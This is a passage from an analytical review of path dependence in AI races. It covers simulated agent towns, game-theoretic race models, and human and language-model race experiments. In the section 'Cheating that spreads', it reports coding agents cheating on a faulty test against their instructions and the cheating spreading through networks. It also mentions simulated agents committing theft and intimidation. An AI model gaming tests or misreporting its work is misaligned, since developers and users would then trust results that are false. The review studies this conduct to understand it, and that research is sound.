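Emergence AI also writes that coordination over long periods tends either to lock in or to fail outright. Five towns with five different populations cannot establish this, and 15 days is a short time for judging whether anything has locked in. Copeland notes that crime in the Gemini town was still rising when the simulation stopped.

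Agents in the mixed town may have influenced each other. Verdict, a trade publication, reports that Claude agents there committed theft and intimidation, which they had not done when they were only with other Claude agents. They may have learned this from the other agents or responded to being victims of it. Either kind of feedback would be worth studying, but again there was only one run.

### Cheating that spreads

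Vaid (2026) studied the spread of misconduct directly in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

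The network experiments are the most relevant to lasting outcomes. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

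A separate experiment removed teammates' influence by showing agents an empty record of their teammates' work. None of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of the 159 in teams of 256 did, so large teams alone did not cause the cheating.

This is good evidence of contagion, but contagion can occur in a system with only one stable outcome. A rough calculation suggests that this was such a system. Suppose an agent cheats with probability 0.44 if at least one neighbour cheated in the round before, and 0.02 otherwise. If x is the share of ordinary agents who cheat, and three quarters of all agents are ordinary, the share in the next round is about

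0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.75x)⁶)

Starting from 11%, this gives 33% after three rounds, close to the 30% that Vaid observed, and then levels off at about 39%. It reaches the same 39% if everybody cheats at the start, so there is no tipping point.

The calculation assumes that one cheating neighbour has the full effect and that more add nothing. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests this is roughly right. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 86% when it contained one and 94% when it contained three. Two stable outcomes would be more likely if agents ignored a single cheat and copied only a majority, because isolated cheating would then die out while widespread cheating sustained itself. One could test for two stable outcomes by starting some networks with 5% cheaters and others with 80%, removing the planted agents, and running both for many more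 rounds.

Whether cheating spreads depends on the task and the model. On a different programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A difference between two real groups of agents could therefore easily come from either the task or the model.

Warnings might create the missing second outcome. When the planted honest agents posted warnings in the networks, 12% of the others were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In a smaller test with one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. If ordinary agents also warned one another whenever they stayed honest, an honest majority would produce many warnings and so protect itself, while a cheating majority would produce few. Vaid fixed who gave the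 warnings, so the experiment did not test this feedback.

In the experiment Vaid discusses, two sets of agents received the same warning. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated, compared with 20% when it had no label. This shows that acceptance weakens a warning. Vaid writes that the warning worked before the system had accepted a cheat and largely failed afterwards, but the experiment did not test the effect of order. Showing that order matters, which is path dependence in the strict sense, would require giving both sets the acceptance and the warning, in opposite orders.

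The evidence on persistence is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not outlast the conversation. But adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%, perhaps because the cheating code was still there to copy.

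### From agents to companies

These experiments show that groups of identical AI agents can settle on different conventions from the same start, and that a majority can persist after the agents that created it have gone. Applying these findings to AI developers requires assumptions that none of the experiments tests.

The experiments differ most from the situation of AI developers in their incentives. The naming game rewards agents for matching, which almost guarantees that a common choice will sustain itself. The agents in the opinion experiment gain nothing whether they match or not. A developer might earn more by racing even when its rivals hold back, and in that case widespread caution would not be stable, however strongly companies imitate one another.

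Companies also differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. In the opinion experiment, all 50 agents have the same β and h. A group whose members have widely different preferences responds more gradually to a change in the majority, which can remove the second outcome. On the other hand, there are only a few leading developers, and early chance mattered most in small groups of agents. These two differences have opposite effects, and the experiments don't show which is stronger among companies.

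If coding agents learn from one another to cheat on tests, their developer may release a product that is less safe than its test results suggest. But the developer can replace the model, clear the agents' shared record or change their instructions. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a note to the shared record stating that the test was known to be faulty cut cheating among GPT-4.1 agents from 86% to 44%. Behavior that persists among agents may therefore be something their developer can quickly change. Whether the developer would want to change it depends on its own incentives, so experiments in which people or language models play an AI race, with payoffs for speed and safety, are more relevant to whether developers reach different lasting safety outcomes.

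## A race game in which safe and unsafe development are both stable

In evolutionary models of AI races, each company follows a simple strategy, such as always skipping safety work, and occasionally compares its earnings with another company's. The more the other company earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Companies in these models don't plan ahead. Safe and unsafe development are both stable if safe development earns more than unsafe development when it is common and less when it is rare.

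*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety each team would give up if teams didn't copy one another and each chose its best reply to the others. In one case, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 50% to 80%. The model has one equilibrium for each set of conditions, so early differences don't affect the outcome. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets companies copy one another. When the prize for winning is far larger than all other income and careless companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, careless development prevails unless the risk of a disaster exceeds 78%, although everyone would do better with safe development once the risk exceeds 33%. With five companies in each race, the 78% threshold rises to 94%. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020)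 applies the same game to companies that differ from one another.

### The rules of the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a race between two companies, both as an evolutionary model and with human players. In every round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development by 1.5. The two companies share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and safety work costs 1. Two safe companies therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 1.4 more per round by choosing unsafe development.

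The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

When the race ends, a company that won or tied may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the maximum risk p multiplied by the fraction of its rounds that were unsafe. With p at 0.6, a winner that was unsafe in half its rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race keeps its round payoffs and faces no setback.

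Suppose companies can only be always safe or always unsafe. Their expected earnings are then:

- safe against safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- safe against unsafe: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4
- unsafe against safe: (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p)
- unsafe against unsafe: (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p)

Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.13, but keeping them safe requires a higher p. A company that switches to unsafe development while all the others are safe wins the whole prize instead of half, which is worth the risk if p is below 0.515. A company that switches to safe development while all the others are unsafe loses every race, so it gains by switching only if p is above 0.921. When p is between 0.515 and 0.921, no company gains by being the only one to switch, so both outcomes are stable.

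### The tipping share

Fernández Domingos and Han give the two limits but not the location of the tipping point between them. The formula and table below are a new derivation from their published payoffs. If a share x of companies is safe and rivals meet at random, a safe company earns 5.4 + 53.6x on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − p)(68 + 53.6x). The two are equal at

x* = (68(1 − p) − 5.4) / (53.6p)

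| Maximum risk p | Unsafe company's earnings against a safe rival (a safe company earns 59) | Unsafe company's earnings against an unsafe rival (a safe company earns 5.4) | Tipping share of safe companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60.8 | 34.0 | none, always ends unsafe |
| 0.55 | 54.7 | 30.6 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 0.70 | 36.5 | 20.4 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 24.3 | 13.6 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% |
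| 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.4 | none, always ends safe |

The advantage of safe over unsafe development is 53.6p(x − x*). The term x − x* matches the factor x − a in the one-variable model from the first section, and 53.6p only sets the speed. At p = 0.7, the tipping point x* is 0.40, the value used for a in that model.

Raising the risk p from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the tipping share by 28 percentage points, so an industry in which half the developers start out safe ends up unsafe at 0.6 and safe at 0.7. Nobody can estimate the equivalent risk for real developers to within ten percentage points. If one group of developers became careful and another careless, a modest difference in the risks they faced would explain this just as well as a difference in how they started.

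With few companies, a single decision can change the outcome. Suppose five companies race one another in pairs. At p = 0.6, a company does better by being safe if at least three of its four rivals are safe. The minimum falls to two at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.8.

Safety is much harder to sustain in a single race among all five companies, because one careless company can then take the whole prize instead of a fifth of it. With the group payoffs of Han and colleagues and the other numbers unchanged, all-safe is stable only if p is above about 0.83, meaning that a careless winner would very probably ruin itself, while all-unsafe is stable at any p.

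The results also depend on a setback harming only the company that caused it. If it wiped out a safe rival's earnings too, turning safe alone would no longer protect a company's earnings. All-unsafe would then be stable at every p below 1, and the tipping share at p = 0.9 would rise from 3% to 12%.

### Companies that respond to a rival's last move

Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and react to it. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move from the second round on. One, called "safe-first" here, starts safe, and the other, "unsafe-first", starts unsafe.

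Always being safe is then no longer stable at any of the risk levels examined. An unsafe-first company that plays against an always-safe one is unsafe for a single round, gains half a step, and stays ahead until the end. Its chance of a setback is p divided by the number of rounds. Even at p = 0.9, it earns about 97 on average, compared with the 59 that two safe companies get.

Safe-first companies are harder to exploit. They earn 59 against each other. Against an always-unsafe rival, they play safe once and then switch to unsafe. This leaves them half a step behind, so they lose the race but avoid the setback, and earn 16.6. At p = 0.9, this is more than the 6.8 an unsafe company earns against another unsafe company. Fernández Domingos and Han accordingly find that safe-first is the only equilibrium at 0.9, and that only the two strategies that start unsafe are equilibria at 0.1 and 0.6.

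Working through the same payoffs for other values of p shows that safe-first and always-unsafe are both equilibria only when p is between about 0.65 and 0.76. This range is about a quarter as wide as before, and none of the three risk levels in the experiment falls inside it.

Even within that range, chance can destabilize both outcomes. In a safe-first population every company acts safely, so always-safe companies earn the same as the rest and can become more common by chance. At p = 0.7, an unsafe-first company profits once about 5% of the population is always safe. Galan and Izquierdo found the same weakness in Axelrod's norms model, where willingness to punish declined unnoticed while everyone complied. The unsafe outcome has a similar weakness. Always-unsafe and unsafe-first companies behave identically when no other types are present, so the population can drift from one to the other.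 Safe-first companies can then spread among unsafe-first ones if p exceeds about 0.61.

Much of safe-first's success depends on the rule that the loser of a race cannot have a setback. If losers could have setbacks, a safe-first company would earn about 3.3 against an always-unsafe rival at p = 0.9, less than the 6.8 it would earn by always being unsafe, and always-unsafe would again be an equilibrium. The rule is hard to defend for AI, since a careless developer in second place can also cause an accident.

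### One long-run distribution

In the evolutionary model, 100 companies revise their strategies by comparing earnings. The chance that a company adopts another's strategy is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is how much more the other company earns and β is the strength of copying. At β = 2, a company that earns 1 more than another has an 88% chance of being its model. At β = 0.01, even a company that earns 10 more has only a 52% chance. With a small probability μ, a company instead picks a strategy at random, which biologists call mutation.

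Mutation rules out permanent lock-in because, by the ergodic theorem, it makes the long-run distribution the same for every starting mix. Fernández Domingos and Han report this stationary distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends in each mix over an unlimited period. A prediction of 98% unsafe play therefore does not mean that companies become trapped in unsafe development. They could still stay there for a very long time, but only runs from different starting mixes could reveal this.

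### What 338 people did

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play the race online, in pairs, for real money. Each participant played one race as a company, and the prize of 100 was worth £2. The main analysis covers the decisions of 338 participants from the second round on.

| Maximum risk p | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 105 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 136 | 56% |

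The data supported neither of the experiment's two preregistered predictions (published before the data were collected). The first was that people would be safer at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. The second was that people's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they were unsafe.

The experimenters added the 0.1 risk level later, after seeing that many people started with unsafe play and then reacted to their rival. Unsafe play was more common at 0.1 than at the other two levels, and simple tests put the probability of differences that large arising by chance at 2.7% and 1.6%. (A caption in the paper reverses the direction.) Those tests wrongly treat the members of a pair as independent. The three levels also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants at 0.1, 23% at 0.6 and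 43% at 0.9. In an analysis that allows for pairs, nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant.

These rates are far from what the model gives with strong copying. In the reconstruction that Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Are More Diverse*, strong copying leads to unsafe play 99% of the time at a risk of 0.1, 98% at 0.6 and 2% at 0.9. The version that fits people best has very weak copying (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes (μ = 0.05). This fit is a modest success, because a population that picked among the four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time, which is not far from the observed rates.

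This much noise would also remove the two stable outcomes. With these values of β and μ, the game with only always-safe and always-unsafe companies has a single stable mixture when p is 0.6 or 0.7. The payoffs alone allow two stable outcomes, but companies copy success too weakly to sustain them against the random changes. Real companies may well copy success more reliably than people in a short online game do, but that would need evidence.

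### Reacting to the rival

The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if that move had been unsafe. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round were also somewhat more likely to make one later, but this link was just short of statistical significance in the fullest version of the analysis.

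The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, those further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe. The p-value for this is 0.048 when the analysis includes the first-round choice and 0.113 when it does not. After a round in which the player was unsafe and the rival was safe, the estimate instead links a bigger lead to more unsafe play.

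These results don't show that one player's move caused the other's. The moves weren't assigned at random, and each move depends on everything both players did before. For example, a player who plans to keep playing unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, and the data would then show the player's unsafe choices following the rival's unsafe moves. Pairs also differ in their overall level of unsafe play. In the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level, the estimate for the rival's last move is less than half as large and has a p-value of 0.057. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates are associations. Pairing people with a computer that plays safe or unsafe moves at random would directly test whether a rival's move has a causal effect.

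Even if this reaction were entirely causal, it would be too weak to produce two stable outcomes within a race. The odds above imply that players choose unsafe roughly 46% of the time after a rival's safe move and 67% after an unsafe one. If the share of unsafe rivals rose by one point, unsafe play in the next round would therefore rise by about 0.2 points, but two stable outcomes require a rise of more than one point. Two rounds after the start, the unsafe share would be about 60% if everybody began unsafe and about 56% if everybody began safe.

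Pham and colleagues call the human results path dependence because an early choice changes what happens later. That is a weaker claim than a lasting difference in outcome, which a race of about ten rounds cannot show. The experiment also did not test the evolutionary process, because participants could not learn from one race to the next or copy a more successful company. It does give some support to one part of the argument, that unsafe conduct by one competitor makes unsafe conduct by the other more likely.

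### The same race with language models

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with AI systems as the players. They first checked whether a model that plays the game also understands it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 41 kinds of question and collected 685 answers.

| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
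| Recalling a rule | 97% |
| Looking up a payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could recite the rules but mostly could not follow the race. Its choices also depended on how the game was presented. A card showing the immediate consequences of each option raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. In another test, the researchers retold the game as several different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story affected how the model played in six comparisons when P stood for safe, but in none of them when Q did. The model had failed the comprehension check for this version too, so its moves there are better evidence of how it responds to wording than of its strategy.

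The paper reports these checks only for Qwen, not for the seven other models used in the main comparison. These seven, several of which are much more capable, may have understood the race far better, but that is an assumption.

The seven models differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were unsafe 56% of the time. For five of the models, the paper also gives the rate at each level of risk over the whole race:

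| Player | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. The table covers only ten races for each model and risk level, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gaps between models are too wide to be due to chance.

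GPT-5.4-nano closely matches people on average, but its individual races differ from theirs. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. In a statistical model of players' choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because both players were Claude Opus 5 and reacted to the risk level in the same way, so the rival's move merely indicated the risk.

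For path dependence, the low variety of play within some models matters more than the variety between models. If copies of one model nearly always play the same way from the same start, there is little early random variation to send races down different paths, and the result depends on which model is chosen. A better test would start some races with a made-up history of several safe rounds and others with several unsafe ones, let two copies of a model play a hundred more rounds, and check whether the two groups of races keep playing out differently. It should include GPT-5.4-nano, whose play varied most.

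Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races of three, four and five copies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

Instructions had a far larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models to act as an executive with one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' taste for risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. A company that handed such decisions to an AI agent could therefore change its conduct in the race by rewriting a sentence in the agent's instructions, whatever its rivals had done in earlier rounds.

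## Models of AI firms that look ahead

In the imitation race game, companies copy whichever company earned more. Real developers think ahead and know that their rivals do too. Foresight might remove the unsafe outcome, because firms that expect a race to end badly for everyone have a reason not to start it. It might instead remove the safe outcome, if each firm expects the other to exploit its restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that both outcomes can remain possible when firms look ahead, but only within a limited range of risk.

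### Two firms and a safety threshold

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the leader's distance above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold rises to the leader's level.

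Until a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

per unit of time. Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. They count their own lost profits as a cost of disaster and ignore all other harm, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the rest.

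Pacing here means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. If both firms race, the distance above the threshold grows by 1 − g per unit of time, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

### Effective hazard and three regions

The hazard changes as the firms pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. If R is the value of endless joint racing divided by the firm's starting profit, the effective hazard is

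1/R − (r − α + β)

They then check two pairs of plans, one in which both firms always race and one in which the firms pace once they are level with each other and with the threshold. A pair is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own plan, whatever the current capabilities and threshold. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
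|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only | below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | pacing only | above 1.0 |

Both cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with the extra profit growth from racing. Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. If the effective hazard is lower than this, racing together is worth more than pacing together. Either firm can secure at least the payoff from racing together by racing on its own, because its rival can at best keep up, so pacing cannot last.

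A firm that takes its rival's path as given gains more from speed, (1 − g)α. If the rival always races, racing therefore remains the firm's best reply until the hazard exceeds this higher cutoff.

The width of the middle region is (1 − g)β. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits, β would be zero and no range of risk would have two outcomes. The two outcomes therefore depend on the harm firms do to each other's business, as well as on the shared danger.

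Pacing also requires a large hazard when the market is growing fast. If joint racing added 20 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, firms that care only about profit would pace only if the effective hazard were at least about 20% a year. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

"Racing only" and "pacing only" refer to these two pairs of plans. Other outcomes are possible when firms can base their choices on the whole history of play. For some parameter values in the middle region, if one firm develops riskily now and the other gets its turn later, both earn more than they would by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that racing is the only possible outcome from a tie on the threshold when risk is low, but the proof assumes heavier discounting than the example uses.

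### Slowing down alone

In the paper's example, r is 3 and the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9, which is inside the middle region. If the firms start tied at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of starting profit and racing is worth 0.345. Both firms would therefore be 16% better off pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium.

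Suppose firm 1 is on the threshold and firm 2 is 0.1 behind. If firm 1 slows to the pacing speed while firm 2 races, firm 2 catches up after 0.2 units of time. Firm 1 earns 0.150 in that time without any risk. If firm 2 then keeps racing, firm 1 has to race from a tie, which adds 0.189. The total is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the short period of safety is not worth losing the lead.

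If firm 2 starts pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370, and firm 1 does better by slowing down. The two cases have the same start, rules and moves until firm 2 catches up, and differ only in what firm 1 expects firm 2 to do next.

### Selection by expectations

In this model, the firms' expectations about each other determine which equilibrium they are in, and the model takes those expectations as given. The timing of a disaster is the only random element, and it does not affect which equilibrium the firms are in. In the artificial stock market, by contrast, random draws determined whether a run ended at a positive price or at zero.

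Rerunning the model many times could not reveal how likely each outcome is, because every run would follow whichever equilibrium the modeller had assumed. The model also has no average waiting time of the kind that comes from counting mistakes or from Kramers' formula. Racing lasts as long as both firms expect it to, so it could continue for decades or end the day they both believe an announcement that it will end. A small early event affects which equilibrium the firms follow only if it changes what they expect. That is plausible, but the model does not include it.

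Firm 1 in the example can justify slowing down without much confidence that firm 2 will pace. Suppose that when firm 2 catches up, firm 1 will learn whether firm 2 is willing to pace. With the payoffs above, slowing down is worthwhile if firm 1 thinks the chance that firm 2 is willing is about 17% or more.

A companion model puts such doubts into the equilibrium itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can stop developing but can never resume. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. "Trust" is the probability that the rival is rational instead. For one set of illustrative parameters, with an average delay of two units of time, the paper's formulas give these results:

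| Trust in the rival | Outcomes for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | stopping becomes likely, and more so as trust rises |

If initial trust is 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%. An early act that raised trust from 8% to 20% could therefore have a large and lasting effect. But the paper takes initial trust as given, so it doesn't explain how a firm's conduct would build or destroy trust.

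### Starting positions within the pacing equilibrium

Even when both firms expect pacing, it may never begin. Under the pacing plans, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. Firms that are level race while below the threshold, and if slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, both do better by racing on, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth and under continuing danger.

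In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's equations give a limit of about 0.65 above the threshold when the firms are tied. When the leader is on the threshold, the limit is a gap of about 0.29 between the leader and the follower.

| Start | Course under the pacing plans |
|---|---|
| Tied, 0.60 above the threshold | both pause for 1.2 units of time, then pace for good |
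| Tied, 0.70 above the threshold | both race until disaster |
| Leader on the threshold, follower 0.28 behind | leader paces, follower catches up, both pace for good |
| Leader on the threshold, follower 0.30 behind | both race until disaster |

Distance and gap together determine which of two basins of attraction the firms start in. Near the boundary between them, small early differences can change the outcome, as in the one-variable model. A wide gap favours racing because the leader would have to wait longer for a rival to catch up and would lose a more valuable lead.

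For other parameter values, the leader's best plan is to race a little further above the threshold, then pause and let both the follower and the threshold catch up. Until the pause, this looks the same as racing forever, so the leader's early behavior can mislead an observer.

The two kinds of dependence call for different remedies. Suppose two tied firms are racing at a distance of 0.70 above the threshold, and an outside authority makes them pause for 0.2 units of time, which reduces that distance to 0.60. Firms that expect pacing would then continue the pause on their own, so a short intervention would have a permanent effect. Firms that expect racing would start racing again as soon as the intervention ended. To prevent this, the authority would have to change what each firm expects of the other, or raise the effective cost of racing until only pacing is an equilibrium.

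In this example, racing does not last, because the hazard grows so quickly that half of all races starting from the threshold end in disaster within 0.66 units of time. Careless conduct leads to disaster, which is the absorbing state.

### When rivals see each other late

A firm can respond only to what it can see, and a rival's most capable internal models may be months ahead of those it has released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the capability brings no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm can then race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time the rival reacts, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps.

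Both firms pace as long as everything they observe fits with pacing, and race forever if anything does not. Whether this threat is enough depends on the lag. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers are those of the example. The paper's condition then gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
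| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 and above | no limit |

With a lag of 0.35, pacing needs a hazard of at least 0.8 instead of 0.5, so racing is the only one of the two outcomes left in the lower part of the middle region. These figures show that a longer lag raises the hazard pacing needs, but they can't be used to set a deadline for disclosure because the model's unit of time has no fixed length in months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the lag.

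Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If two firms are tied and one slows down alone, that firm earns less and the risk stays the same, because its rival still sets the frontier. For this part of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium, which checks only whether a firm would depart from the expected course of play. Joint racing passes this test even when the hazard is very high.

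The companion model shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether firms can resume after stopping. If stopping is permanent and rivals see it at once, endless racing is not an equilibrium once the danger outweighs the gain from further progress, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. Endless racing is an equilibrium again if news of a stop is slow to reach the rival, with an average delay of more than 15 units of time in the numerical example.

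Faster news isn't always better, though, because a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a trust of about 8%, cutting the average delay below 2.3 units eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms stop together. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

### Three labs and one racing outcome

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also assumes that companies anticipate one another, and finds a single outcome, in which they race. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the "takeoff period". This period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's chance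 of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

A slower lab arrives later but with more safety knowledge. Gan calls the resulting fall in total hazard per month of delay "the value of a month". Each lab slows down until that value has fallen to a hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept another month of delay. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, the hurdle is the discount rate r, or 0.25% a month. For one of N racing labs it is

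Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs this comes to 8.3% a month. It is so much higher because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds and also gains a better chance at the prize.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
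| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest's sensitivity so that racing labs would choose a 50% share. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and neither this model nor those of Fudenberg and Koh estimates the real risk.

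If the value of a month rises steadily with the research share, it meets the hurdle at only one share, so at most one racing equilibrium in which all labs behave alike can lie below the upper limit on research. The value rises this way in Gan's main case, and numerical checks confirm that no lab would gain by departing from a 50% share. The checks do not prove that this is the only equilibrium. The labs might, for example, settle on different shares.

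In some variants, the value of a month also does not rise steadily with the research share. With a takeoff period of nine months, it peaks at a share of 16% and then falls. In principle, a slow race and a race at the highest possible share could then both pass the basic test for an equilibrium. Gan reports no such pair, but this variant would be the place to look for one.

### How rivals respond to one lab's restraint

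Two stable outcomes would be possible only if one lab's restraint led the others to show enough restraint too. In Gan's main case, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals don't change their speed, because the prize is exactly three times the value a lab keeps if it loses. With a larger prize the rivals would also slow down a little, and with a smaller one they would speed up.

A drastic cut by one lab does lower the chance of catastrophe. If that lab goes from 50% to 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and that chance falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6%. When only one lab cuts, it practically leaves the contest, but the other two still compete with each other. With Gan's payoffs, their hurdle falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5% a month.

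Thus, if one lab cuts by 50 points, each of the others cuts by 15, and they return to 50% if the first lab does. The group does not move on to a self-sustaining slow outcome. A voluntary pledge by all three to use the common rule's share would also fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

If developers resemble these labs, there is only one outcome to explain. Conduct can still differ greatly, but the differences come from different conditions. For example, going from three labs to two cuts the research share from 50% to 11%, and halving the contest's sensitivity cuts it to 8%.

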